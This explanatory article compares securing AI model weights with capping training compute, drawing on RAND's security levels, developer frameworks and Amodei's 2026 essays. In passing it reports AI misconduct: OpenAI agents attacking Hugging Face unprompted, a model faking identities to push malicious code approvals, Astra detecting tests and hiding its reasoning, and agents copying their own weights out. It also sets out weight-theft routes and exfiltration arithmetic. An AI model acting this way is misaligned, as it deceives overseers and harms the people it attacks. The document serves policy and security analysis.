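# Model weight security as a substitute for compute caps in AI developers' plans

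## What are weight security and compute caps, and how could one replace the other?

Weight security and compute caps are two ways of keeping dangerous AI models out of the wrong hands. Weight security protects a finished model from thieves. A compute cap forbids training any model with more than a set amount of computation. Several AI developers and some of their employees have published plans that rely on security, often with government help, and set no cap. The plans rarely present security as a substitute for a cap, but they raise the question of whether good enough security would make a cap unnecessary.

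### Weights and copies

A modern AI model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple processing units and the connections between them. Each connection has a strength, expressed as a number called a weight. During training, an algorithm feeds the network enormous amounts of text, images or other data and adjusts the weights to reduce the network's mistakes. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough chips can run the model or train it further.

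Weights are very expensive to produce but very cheap to copy. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a first training stage that takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, estimated the size of the resulting weight files in terabytes, which a handful of ordinary hard drives can hold.

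RAND also noted that reproducing the weights requires the computing power, data, improved algorithms and everything else that went into the original, while using a stolen copy requires only computing power to run the model and knowledge of its architecture (the layout of the network). A thief might work out the architecture from the weights themselves. RAND cited a reported training cost of $78 million for GPT-4, against an estimated running cost of less than half a cent per thousand tokens, or about 750 words. Those figures are out of date, but reproducing a model takes far more resources than running a stolen copy, whatever the exact prices.

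The large size of the weights file helps defenders a little, because terabytes take time to move across a network and defenders can watch for the traffic. An engineer, by contrast, can memorize the architecture. This is one reason RAND treats the weights as easier to protect than the architecture or the training data.

A stolen copy also lacks most of its developer's safeguards. Customers normally use a closed model through the developer's servers, where the developer can screen requests and answers, check customers' identities and close accounts. Whoever holds the stolen weights can run the model without these controls. The copy keeps its training to refuse harmful requests, but the holder can train that away. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect that adversaries could remove safeguards and strengthen a stolen model in harmful domains. Bengio and colleagues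 similarly write that open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download, cannot be recalled and have safeguards that are easier to remove.

An incident in July 2026 gave a harmless example of the difference. While investigating an intrusion into its systems, the model-sharing platform Hugging Face gave the attacker's commands to commercially hosted models for analysis. The providers' guardrails blocked the requests, according to the security firm ElcomSoft's *An AI agent broke into Hugging Face* (2026). Hugging Face then ran the analysis on its own infrastructure using GLM 5.2, an open-weight model, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The incident is evidence about a hosting company's filters, which don't come with the weights, but not about how easily someone can remove refusals from the weights, since Hugging Face didn't need to do that.

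### Training compute, caps and thresholds

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. The unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP. For a single training run the sum is simple:

training compute = number of chips × operations per second per chip × seconds of training

FLOP is a total count of operations, unlike FLOP per second, which measures hardware speed. Ten thousand chips that each sustain 4 × 10^14 operations a second perform about 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP in a hundred days. Rules must also specify which operations count. For example, the Future of Privacy Forum explains in *California's SB 53* that a California law on frontier models adds later fine-tuning to the initial training.

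Regulators use this number because it roughly tracks what a model can do. A recital of the EU's AI Act (in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*) calls it one of the relevant approximations of capability. Compute also has a practical advantage over algorithms and data, which are intangible, as Hendrycks and colleagues note. It comes from physical chips that a government can locate and count.

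A compute cap is a limit on training compute, or on its growth, that no developer may exceed. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a cap of 10^24 FLOP. Its draft treaty bans larger training runs and requires approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. This limit is tight, because the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, according to an estimate cited in the paper.

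A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which certain duties apply. The AI Act sets one at 10^25 FLOP. According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, a general-purpose model trained with more compute than that is presumed to have "high impact capabilities" and is therefore classed as a model with systemic risk. The threshold does not itself limit how much compute a developer may use.

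The important distinction between compute thresholds is what happens to a developer who crosses them, and the terms used in the literature can obscure it. Scher and colleagues call their ban a "Strict Threshold". *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) separates "strict" thresholds, above which the activity is prohibited, from "regulated" ones, above which it requires a licence or monitoring. A threshold's size is not a reliable guide either, since the ban in the draft treaty applies at a tenth of the European threshold.

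### Four routes to a comparable model

Suppose that one developer has trained a model with a dangerous capability. Another actor can come to hold something comparable in four ways.

- **Theft.** The actor steals the weights. RAND catalogued 38 methods of attack that could contribute to this, from exploiting unpatched software to bribing staff and armed break-in.
- **Independent training.** The actor assembles chips, data and researchers and trains its own model. Stolen methods can help: METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, an essay by a group that evaluates AI models, notes that thieves may want "algorithmic secrets" in order to build models of their own.
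- **Distillation.** The actor puts a great many questions to the model through ordinary access and trains another model on the answers. RAND includes distillation in its list of attacks, but someone who distils a model in this way never touches the file and may need no more than a customer account.
- **Download.** Some developer, perhaps a different one, publishes the weights of a comparable model.

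Weight security blocks theft. Good security around code and computing clusters may also slow down an actor trying to train a model with someone else's methods, but it cannot stop a competent team with its own chips. A compute cap limits independent training, and it applies to the original developer as much as to any follower. It also indirectly prevents theft, distillation and downloading of models above the cap, because nobody has trained them, but it does not protect models trained below it.

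The two measures can also support each other. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) points out that an agreement that covers running AI systems as well as training them would have to monitor every running copy. One promising way to do that is to confine the weights to a small number of sites, which requires extremely strong security. So someone who favours a cap has reasons to want weight security as well, and the disagreement is over whether security is enough without the cap.

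### The argument for substitution

Security is appealing partly because a developer can begin on its own, while a cap has to bind everyone who could break it. Scher and colleagues, who want a global halt, estimate that if the United States paused alone, it might gain around six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. Security also lets the developer keep building larger models and benefiting from them.

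Developers' plans rarely set out the whole argument, so what follows is a reconstruction.

Premise 1 (theft): Developers can prevent the theft of their weights.

Premise 2 (rivals): Few others can train an equivalent model soon.

Premise 3 (methods): The methods needed to train such a model spread slowly.

Premise 4 (leakage): The capability does not leak by other routes, such as distillation or open release.

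Premise 5 (holder): The holder of the secured model is itself safe.

Conclusion: Securing the weights protects the world from the dangerous capability about as well as a compute cap would.

The premises about theft, rivals, methods and leakage together support the intermediate claim that, for some useful period, only the holder has the capability. The premise about the holder is then needed to conclude that this exclusive possession is safe.

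Preventing theft supports the narrowest claim, that the developer's copy remains the only copy. If prevention fails, the thief gets the result of the developer's whole investment without needing to know how to train a model. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, warns that such a theft could erase years of technological advantage. METR adds that the exposure is hard to undo. A developer can end the risks of public access or internal use by stopping that activity, but the risk of theft lasts as long as the weights exist. A cap that people obey is stronger on this point for any model above the ceiling, because there are no weights to steal.

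The argument depends on the premise about rivals because securing one developer's weights limits access to a capability only if others can't train an equivalent model. If five other companies can do so this year, even excellent security at one developer protects only one of six such models. Every other developer would then need the same protection, and anyone who wanted a dangerous model could try to get it from the least careful of them. Restricting training could prevent the other models from being built, which no amount of security at the leading developer can do.

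How long a company remains the only one with a capability depends on who knows how to train models with less compute. Scher and colleagues cite a historical trend in which the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today would take about 4 × 10^24 FLOP in three years, within reach of many more organisations. The leading company can keep its lead if the better methods stay secret, but if everyone learns them, others can match its models without stealing the weights, and security will only have delayed them. That delay may still be valuable, for example if defenders use it to repair vulnerable software. The same trend also weakens a fixed compute cap, because models just under the cap become more capable every year. Scher and colleagues would restrict research into algorithms for this reason.

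The claim that others cannot get a model's capabilities without its weights depends on the absence of leakage. This is an awkward premise for a developer to rely on, because someone else can make it false. A company might guard its weights perfectly and still see a competitor publish a model with the same capabilities. RAND holds that securing particular copies of a model has no value once the model is public, and the reasoning extends fairly naturally to a secured model with a public equivalent. A developer has more control over leakage by distillation, but only by limiting what it sells.

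The risks discussed so far come from outsiders. METR's essay describes risks inside the company, where employees could secretly misuse a powerful model, and an AI agent with unintended goals could sabotage research or copy its own weights to outside machines. Security helps prevent that copying, since barriers that keep a thief from taking the weights out can also stop the model from doing so. It does little about misuse that the company's own leadership approves. The Hugging Face intrusion also didn't require anyone to steal a model first. According to the German broadcaster DW, OpenAI said that its own models, including one it had not yet released, were involved. If the premise about the holder is false, the conclusion fails even if the other premises are true. Unlike security, a sufficiently low cap would limit the holder too.

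The argument needs all five premises. If each had an independent 80 per cent chance of being true, the chance that all five were true would be about 33 per cent. The real premises are neither independent nor simply true or false, so this only illustrates how quickly confidence falls when an argument needs several premises. How fully each premise must hold depends on whom the security is meant to keep out.

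### Terrorists, criminals, companies and states

The case for replacing compute caps with weight security is strongest against terrorists. They lack the chips and staff to train a frontier model, and even imperfect security may be enough to stop them from stealing one. But they need only a fixed level of capability, such as expert help with a pathogen, so a published model that reaches that level will serve them even if it is two years behind the leader. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore think that the public release of weights capable of assisting with weapons of mass destruction may be a far greater threat than theft by a rival superpower. Against terrorists, then, the case depends mostly on the premise about leakage.

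Like terrorists, criminals can't train a leading model, but some of them are much better than terrorists at breaking into computers. Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the RAND report, describes attackers ranging from opportunistic criminals seeking money to well-resourced state operations. RAND's five security levels follow that range. Criminals could also sell what they steal, so a foreign intelligence service whose own hackers failed to steal a model's weights might still be able to buy them.

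Rival companies pose a different problem because a large competitor has capital, chips and researchers, and can lawfully read papers, hire people and train its own model. Security protects the leader's commercial advantage but does not hold back the competitor's capabilities for long unless the premises about rivals and methods are true. Whether that matters for safety depends on how careful the competitor is.

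Rival states can use every route, and the most capable of them are also the most capable of theft. Hendrycks and colleagues call security against superpowers "implausible". In their view, it could take years of extreme focus and would drive away foreign researchers on whom American companies depend. They would secure weights against terrorists and ideological insiders, and would restrain rival states through the threat of sabotage against any project that looks like a bid for dominance. In a safety framework quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), one developer promises controls that make theft extremely difficult for "non-state actors, and eventually state-level actors". Until those controls extend to state-level actors, that developer's security can replace a cap only for terrorists and most criminals, at best. A rival state that cannot steal the model may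 still be able to train one.

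## What do developers' plans say about securing weights and limiting compute?

In 2023, OpenAI's leaders suggested that companies might one day limit the growth of training compute. In later plans, developers mostly did not propose limits on compute and promised to protect weights more strongly as models became more capable. In 2026, Anthropic's chief executive also asked for limits on the pace of AI development, but he did not want governments to do this by limiting compute.

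### OpenAI's proposals of 2023

OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and Beyond* (February 2023) describes how the company is preparing for artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which it means AI systems that are generally smarter than humans. In it, chief executive Sam Altman wrote that at some point it might be important for the most advanced projects to agree to "limit the rate of growth of compute used for creating new models". This would be a mild compute cap, because the largest permitted training run would still grow every year, but more slowly than companies would otherwise choose. The suggestion was tentative, and Altman gave no rate or date.

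Three months later, in *Governance of Superintelligence* (May 2023), Altman and two other founders of OpenAI, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, moved the limit from compute to capability. They suggested that leading developers could agree, with the backing of a new international organisation, to cap the yearly growth in capability. Any project above some threshold of capability, or of resources such as compute, would come under an international authority that could inspect systems, require audits, restrict deployment and set levels of security. Security was therefore one tool among several and did not replace the limit on growth.

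Slowing compute growth is different from slowing capability growth because methods also improve. Suppose an agreement lets the largest training run double each year, while the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year, as in the trend that Scher and colleagues cite. After one year, the largest run can achieve what would have taken six times the original limit with the earlier methods. A limit on compute growth restrains only the doubling, whereas a limit on capability would have to account for the full factor of six. However, anyone with the right records can count chips and hours, while capability has no agreed unit, and OpenAI's leaders did not offer one in 2023.

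### A personal view from Anthropic

Sam Bowman led a technical safety research group at Anthropic when he published *The Checklist* (Bowman, 2024), his own account of what a company like Anthropic would have to do. He warns that nothing in it commits Anthropic and that most of his colleagues would disagree with at least a few major points. He organises it around "transformative AI", meaning AI that could replace a human in any job a person can do remotely. He assumes, without being certain, that if such AI is possible, somebody will probably build it this decade, and that substantially superhuman systems could follow within months or a few years.

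For the period before transformative AI, Bowman calls staying close to the frontier "perhaps our top priority", subject to potentially very demanding safety constraints, because Anthropic's safety research depends on access to the newest technology. A company that can't find enough compute, or that botches a major training run, loses most of its chance to contribute. A compute limit that Anthropic adopted by itself would therefore work against this priority, though a cap that bound every developer would not change Anthropic's place in the race.

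In Bowman's plan, security requirements rise with capability. At the time, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its public safety framework, assigned models to AI Safety Levels (ASLs) according to how much protection they warranted. Bowman expects the first models with a non-negligible risk of catastrophe to need the ASL-3 security standard, largely so that bad actors cannot steal the weights and disable the safeguards. Early transformative AI would probably need ASL-4, which requires defending against all but the most sophisticated attacks by nation states. He describes ASL-3 as fairly close to familiar industry practice. ASL-4 is much more demanding, and he thinks it is roughly the most Anthropic could do without heavily interfering with its research and products. He would also protect algorithmic secrets, which he thinks could be much harder.

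His estimate of that upper limit creates a problem for the plan. Broadly superhuman models would call for ASL-5 precautions, and Bowman thinks adequate ones will exist in time only if AI systems have already sped up safety research. If superhuman systems follow as soon as he assumes they could, a company might have the models that most need protection within months of reaching the strictest security it can comfortably work under. It would then have to accept much slower research, train the models with security it knows is too weak, or wait.

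Bowman's goals for the preparation period include the conditional pause in the 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, but no ceiling on compute. Under that policy, Anthropic tested its models for dangerous capabilities and was to pause further deployment, further scaling, or both if it could not fully and demonstrably mitigate the risk. This limits compute only for a company that falls short of its own standard, so one whose safeguards keep up may train as large a model as it likes. Bowman also worried about pausing too readily, since a clearly unwarranted pause would be very costly and would damage Anthropic's credibility for no real benefit. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped its pledge to pause.

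Bowman also briefly mentions a problem of timing. A developer might train a model under moderate security and discover afterwards that it needs much stronger protection, when the weights have already spent some time behind the weaker defences. He therefore wants evaluations to trigger early, with a buffer before the real danger level, and hopes better forecasts will make the buffer less of a guess. A compute cap would not need such forecasts, because the developer knows roughly how much compute a run will use before it starts.

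### What the companies' safety frameworks promise

OpenAI and Google DeepMind have frameworks similar to Anthropic's. Each company names dangerous capabilities, tests for them and promises more protection once a model reaches them. None of the three frameworks sets a maximum for training compute. Earlier versions of Anthropic's policy mentioned compute only to schedule tests. They required a new round of evaluation after a fourfold increase in "effective compute", which is the number of operations adjusted for better methods.

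In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind used RAND's security levels to recommend protection at about SL2 for models that could give substantial help with weapons of mass destruction, and at about SL4 for models that could fully automate AI research. The company wrote that some protective measures have much less social value if other developers do not adopt them, and that its own measures would effectively reduce the risk to society only if all relevant organisations provided similar protection. It added that whether it followed the framework's protocols might depend on what other developers did.

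Google DeepMind is stating the premise about rivals here, and it would benefit if that premise were true. It responds that everyone should be careful, but a private framework cannot make that happen, and the admission gives a competitor no particular reason to spend money on precautions.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework comes closer to a limit on training. At the "High" capability level, the framework requires safeguards and security controls. At "Critical", OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. The halt depends on what the model can do and how well OpenAI can protect it, not on how much compute is used. However, OpenAI may relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable protections, as Rodriguez (2026) points out in *Why Silicon Valley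 can’t slow down AI on its own*.

Rodriguez recounts that in 2026 OpenAI found its model Astra to be extremely good at hacking and paused its largest training run for a few weeks to tighten security and run more tests. During those weeks, a security requirement partly served as a compute cap. But OpenAI decided when to start and end the pause, and no other developer had to join.

### Amodei in June 2026: compute as a trigger for testing

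Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published three long essays on AI policy in mid-to-late 2026, and his position changed noticeably between them. *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June, compared advanced AI to cars, aircraft and drugs, which are essential to the economy but can kill many people if badly designed or operated. He wanted regulation modelled on that of the Federal Aviation Administration, the American agency that certifies aircraft.

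The June proposal uses compute only to determine which models must be tested. A qualified third party would test models above a compute threshold for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. If the results showed an unacceptable risk, the government could block or deter deployment. Under a separate security requirement, developers of advanced models would have to protect their weights to a strong standard, regularly hire people to attack their systems and find weaknesses, and work with the government to defend against "major threat actors".

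These measures don't stop a company from training a larger model. The government can't block a model until deployment, when the weights already exist and are worth stealing, so testing cannot replace security here. If anything, a model that fails its tests badly needs the strongest security, because it will stay on the developer's servers while everyone learns that it is dangerous.

The size of the threshold also shows that it is unlike a cap. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile opinion piece, includes the claim that draft legislation from Anthropic defines frontier models as those above 10^25 FLOP, while current frontier models take about 10^27. The complaint is that such a low threshold would cover too many companies. A cap at 10^25 FLOP would ban the models that Anthropic itself sells.

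Amodei allowed that governments might need more aggressive measures if the most powerful systems came to resemble weaponizable nuclear materials more than aircraft, which he thought could happen "perhaps relatively soon". He did not want to design those measures yet. He thought legislation written in 2023 or 2024 would have run a high risk of creating pointless requirements and missing the real dangers, and that getting too far ahead again carried the same risk.

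He has been much more willing to limit compute abroad. The Decoder describes the June essay's foreign policy as an alliance of democracies that wall themselves off from autocracies through supply chains and export controls, which are rules on selling technology to other countries. Anthropic makes a similar case in a post that describes two possible versions of 2028. In one, the United States has tightened its export controls and disrupted distillation by Chinese companies, and democracies set the rules for AI. In the other, it has left the loopholes open and Chinese firms have been catching up. Export controls limit how many chips a rival can get and so, indirectly, the size of its training runs. They support the premise that few others can train an equivalent model, and they leave American companies free to train whatever they can afford.

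### September 2026: slower progress without a halt

By September Amodei had concluded, for two reasons, that companies needed to slow down too. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was increasingly able to help build the next generation of AI (recursive self-improvement). The second was that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face without being asked. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, worries that in 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents, equally badly aligned with what people want, could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked computers).

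Neither reason involves theft. The argument for substitution depends on the holder of the secured model being safe, and Amodei had started to doubt this for the whole industry. He notes that similar but less severe incidents had occurred at Anthropic.

Amodei's remedy has three parts. Frontier companies would give outside evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress", with government support where the law makes such agreements difficult. Democratic governments would also try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Companies would have to take adequate time to align and safeguard their models, and the evaluators would confirm that they had. He says explicitly that this pacing does not mean halting training or technical progress. La Tercera's *Dario Amodei pide bajar la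 velocidad de la IA* summarises the idea as a speed limit, with tests, audits and security measures before a company crosses certain levels of capability.

The September plan combines security with measures against China. *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, an opinion piece in The New Indian Express, lists chip controls, a crackdown on distillation and tighter security, and objects that Amodei wants the United States to slow down and widen its lead at the same time. The two aims are less contradictory than they sound, because a country with a long lead can give up some of it to do safety work, and it keeps the lead longer if rivals can't steal weights, distil models or buy chips. On this reading, security lets the United States slow down without losing its lead, rather than serving as a substitute for slowing down.

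According to the same piece, Amodei concedes that limits on inputs may be "gameable". Compute is an input, so this is the closest thing in the September essay to an argument against a compute cap. He looks instead to SALT, the arms talks in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their missiles, as a precedent for limiting recursive self-improvement. The New Indian Express finds the comparison unconvincing because satellites could count missiles, whereas nobody can measure the rate of self-improvement from outside a data centre. One that is training a successor model looks just like one that is answering users' questions.

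Amodei's plan partly addresses this by placing evaluators inside the companies, which he calls the key step for verifying any commitment to pacing. That could work at Anthropic or OpenAI, but it is harder to imagine in a Chinese laboratory. His plan for coordination with China has four levels, which The New Indian Express describes as running from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons up to a full pause. The plan therefore includes a pause, but at the level where verification would be most difficult.

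### November 2026: blocking by capability

On 30 November Amodei published a sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which proposes five principles for legislation: risk assessments, mandatory tests and audits, outside evaluators inside every frontier company, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and rules for the overall pace of development. Under the last principle, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, he would rather have a qualified agency block the training or deployment of models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety than set caps on compute. Hot Air reports the same preference and adds that the agency could act against models that are too capable for their safeguards even if they present no imminent risk. Both articles name CAISSI, an AI safety body within the American standards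 agency NIST, as a candidate for the job. Amodei proposes no figures for the thresholds.

Amodei's agency could allow a model that a compute cap would forbid, and the reverse. Suppose one developer trains a model with 10^27 FLOP and can show that both its safety work and its security are excellent. Another reaches the same dangerous capability with 10^25 FLOP through better methods, but keeps the weights on poorly protected servers. A cap of 10^26 FLOP would allow only the second model, while the agency would allow only the first.

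This is a real advantage, but it depends on somebody judging capability correctly and in time. To block training, the agency has to act on a forecast of what the finished model will be able to do. Amodei's June proposal would have let the government act at deployment, but he now asks for risk assessments whenever a company starts to train a new frontier model or use one internally. The change matters for theft because a blocked training run produces no weights. It also means that the regulator, too, faces Bowman's problem of discovering too late how much protection a model needs.

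Security was a separate duty in June and is now one of the conditions for training. As Hot Air describes the testing principle, outside testers would attack a company's defences around its weights and algorithmic secrets, and weak security could be grounds for stopping a training run. This ties limits on training to security, so a company could get permission for a larger model by improving its security, provided that its alignment work was also good enough.

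The speed limit would bar a company from using a significantly more capable model to improve later frontier models for an initial 60 to 90 days, which the agency could extend. There would probably be exceptions for safety and security work. The company could still train the model and could presumably sell it during the wait. Securing the weights, however well, would not exempt the company from the wait.

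Anthropic also began to apply some of these ideas to itself. It delayed the start of pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of training, from November to January. According to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, the company wanted time to improve the protection of its weights and the alignment of its models, and no incident prompted the delay. Anthropic also set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and planned to move more research into similar environments. After training a model that advances the frontier, it would wait 14 days before using it for capabilities research. Amodei admits this is a much shorter wait than he wants the law to require.

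Mathur gives Amodei's estimate that leading American companies are often only a few months apart and that Chinese models are generally six to 12 months behind. If every American developer delayed by six weeks and Chinese developers lost no time, the delay would use up between about an eighth and a quarter of the American lead, and several such delays in a row would use up all of it. That gives Amodei a reason to ask for export controls in the same essay, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, identifies three chip bills that Amodei supports. Mowshowitz agrees with Amodei that the United States has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions, but is much less convinced that careful engineering and moderate caution will make the models safe.

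Hours after Amodei's essay appeared, Altman and Brockman published their own proposal. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) describes it as a flexible limit on how much smarter than humans a superintelligence could become. The limit would rest on standards that companies agree among themselves, and Diario TI notes that the proposal gives the government no specific role. OpenAI also proposed a common measure of capability based on perplexity, a score for how badly a model predicts text. Amodei welcomed that as a step forward. OpenAI's leaders had wondered about limiting compute in February 2023, but they were now again proposing to limit capability, this time with a possible unit for measuring it.

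### Do any of the plans choose security over a cap?

It is hard to find a developer who says explicitly that good security makes a compute cap unnecessary. Amodei comes closest in his November essay, where he considers caps but prefers an agency that can block training. Security is only part of what a company would have to show that agency, so citing the essay as evidence that Anthropic wants security instead of limits leaves out most of the fifth principle.

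Several plans, including Google DeepMind's framework and Amodei's June proposal, do not mention a compute cap. Neither omission implies a rejection. A company's framework describes what that company will do, and a company cannot impose a cap on everyone. Amodei said in June that stronger measures might become necessary, but he did not name them.

The remaining plans combine security with some other restraint. In 2023, OpenAI's leaders paired it with a limit on capability growth. Bowman's plan, as written, relies on Anthropic's promise to pause scaling if safeguards fell behind, which Anthropic has since withdrawn. OpenAI's framework includes the halt at the Critical level, and Amodei's autumn essays include the speed limit and the power to block. Under most of these plans, a developer that improves its safeguards can keep scaling indefinitely.

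### Why developers avoid caps

The most common reason is competition with authoritarian states. Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build AI first and that the benefits are great, and he believes that companies can build it safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. OpenAI's leaders argued in 2023 that preventing superintelligence would take something like a global surveillance regime, and that even this might fail.

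These are arguments against a halt, but a cap need not halt training. The limit on compute growth that Altman suggested in February 2023 would have let every developer keep training larger models each year. A cap could also be set well above the largest training run to date. The argument about China is stronger against a cap that binds only American companies, but it applies equally to Amodei's own speed limit, which he defends by pointing to export controls and the American lead. It isn't obvious why the same defense would not work for a cap.

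Safety research is another reason. Bowman's researchers need frontier models to study, and Amodei says that slowing down in 2023 would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria, because the models of that time were too weak to deceive anyone seriously or act coherently in the world. By September 2026, he was describing current models as an almost endless "gold mine of insight". If that is right, researchers now have plenty to work on, and a cap at today's level would hinder safety research much less than it would have three years ago. It would still cost the companies a great deal of business, and readers may reasonably wonder how much that influences their position. Hot Air accuses Amodei of wanting rules that hold back his competitors. The accusation is poor evidence about his motives, but a company that sells access to ever larger models has an interest in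 which limit a government picks.

The remaining reason, that limits on inputs can be gamed, is the only one aimed specifically at compute. It is plausible, since a developer under a cap could move work from the counted training run to a later stage that the rule overlooks, or use better methods to get more from the same number of operations. But a limit based on capability depends on tests, which can also be gamed, sometimes by the model itself. Rodriguez reports that in safety tests Astra could detect around half the time that it was being tested, and that it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that people were reading. The testers told OpenAI that they could not determine whether the model was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway.

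## What would it take to keep weights from being stolen, and how close are developers?

Developers could probably protect their weights from most criminals with existing methods. Protecting them from the most capable states' hackers would take years of construction and slow research, and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI claims to have done it. People agree much less on how soon models will need that much protection.

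### RAND's scale

The standard reference is RAND's report *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), which draws on interviews with 32 experts, including security staff at leading AI companies and government specialists. RAND sorts attacks into five classes by the skill, money and access behind them. It also defines five security levels, each describing the protection a developer needs against the attack class with the same number.

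| Level | Attackers it should withstand | Typical measures it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers who attack at random | Multifactor login, access logs, a standard cloud provider |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Encrypted weights kept only on servers; outside security tests |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, well-resourced terrorists, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | A few central copies; interfaces that make copying hard; staff screening |
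| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hackers, who can run more than 100 a year | Separate hardware for the weights; limits on outgoing data |
| SL5 | The handful of operations that the most capable states treat as top priorities | Complete network isolation or tamperproof devices; armed guards |

RAND describes its top security level, SL5, more cautiously than the others. A system at SL1 to SL4 "can likely thwart" its attackers, while one at SL5 "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most" of its attackers. Even that weaker claim would be hard to check, because a state that steals weights has strong reason to hide the theft, and most intrusions by advanced attackers go undiscovered for years.

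RAND groups attacks into nine categories. Four belong to ordinary computer security: running unauthorised code, using stolen credentials, defeating the system that checks credentials, and bypassing that system, for example through a forgotten copy on a less secure server. The other five are attacks specific to AI systems, access to isolated networks or stray signals, physical intrusion, compromised suppliers, and the recruitment or coercion of people. Strength in one category does not make up for weakness in another, so a developer with strong encryption can still lose its weights through a bribed employee. RAND's experts thought that a top-priority state operation using bribery against a company with only SL1 protection would have a better than 80 per cent chance of success.

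The experts broadly agreed on SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about almost everything at the top of the scale. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could significantly hinder a top-priority state operation. RAND's SL5 is therefore an informed compromise, and a developer could carry out every measure on the list and still misjudge how secure its weights are.

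### How the defences work

The simplest defence is to limit how many people and machines can access the weights. At SL3, a developer keeps the weights in a few central places, on dedicated machines, and researchers cannot make their own copies. RAND suggests allowing at most 20 people to copy the weights and at most 50 to work with them directly on an isolated network. Some of its experts thought weights could not be secure unless the number of people with access fell to the low tens, while others thought this unnecessary or unworkable.

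Most employees can use a model without reading its weights. The developer can put the weights behind an interface that accepts and returns text, so that an employee, or a thief using the employee's account, can query the model but cannot copy the file. Security staff have to review every function in the interface, because repeated calls to one that looks harmless may gradually leak the weights. These restrictions would make work harder for some researchers, including some who work on safety. RAND notes that popular software for debugging and for interpretability research (the study of how a network works inside) gives full access to the weights and so would fail the SL3 benchmark.

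Requiring two people's approval guards against a single dishonest or careless employee. At SL3, at least two people must approve a change to sensitive code, and copying the full weights requires approval from several people, including a senior executive. SL4 adds a delay of at least 24 hours before a change to the code around the weights takes effect, so someone who has taken over several employees' computers cannot propose and approve a change overnight. Requiring multiple approvals depends on the approvers judging independently, which AI models can now try to undermine. The UK AI Security Institute found that Anthropic's Mythos model had created fake online identities to press people into approving malicious changes to an open-source project.

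Limits on outgoing data make use of the size of the file. Suppose that the weights fill 1 terabyte, or 1,000 gigabytes. Over an unrestricted connection of 10 gigabits per second, a thief could copy them in about 13 minutes. RAND's SL4 benchmark proposes limiting everything that leaves the protected system to perhaps 5 per cent of the size of the weights each year, here 50 gigabytes, with hardware that cannot send data any faster. In that case:

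time to copy = size of file ÷ permitted outflow = 1,000 GB ÷ 50 GB a year = 20 years

The thief may not need the whole file, however. RAND warns that a version compressed to 4 bits per weight can work decently, and that a quarter of a model might be enough if the model consists of many specialised parts. If the original uses 16 bits per weight, compression reduces the file to 250 gigabytes. A quarter of that is about 63 gigabytes, which the thief could copy out in 15 months. RAND therefore recommends setting the limit as if the file were at most a tenth of its real size. With the resulting allowance of 5 gigabytes a year, the same theft would take more than 12 years.

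Answers sent to customers count towards the same limit. If a token takes up about 4 bytes as plain text, a service that produces 10 billion tokens a day sends out 40 gigabytes and would use up the looser annual allowance of 50 gigabytes in 30 hours. The developer could divide the service among 300 protected systems, each with its own allowance, but a thief who got into all of them could then copy the terabyte in less than a month. RAND's experts argued heatedly about these limits, which some considered extremely useful and nearly painless and others considered ineffective and very harmful to legitimate use. Given these figures, the limits seem to suit a research cluster, which can keep most of its data inside, much better than a busy commercial service. They also protect less if small models become dangerous, because a small file takes less time to copy out.

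A running model is harder to encrypt than a stored one because a chip must decrypt the weights before computing with them. Confidential computing decrypts them inside a sealed part of the processor. The key is generated there and never leaves, and the processor runs only code that the developer has checked and signed in advance. That code returns the model's answers but cannot return the weights or the key, so even an administrator who controls the rest of the machine sees only encrypted data. RAND's experts overwhelmingly favoured this defence, though it was not ready for production in mid-2024. Commercial AI chips still fall short of what SL5 requires. NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, for example, depend on a separate processor for part of the protection, and commercial chips are not designed to resist physical tampering.

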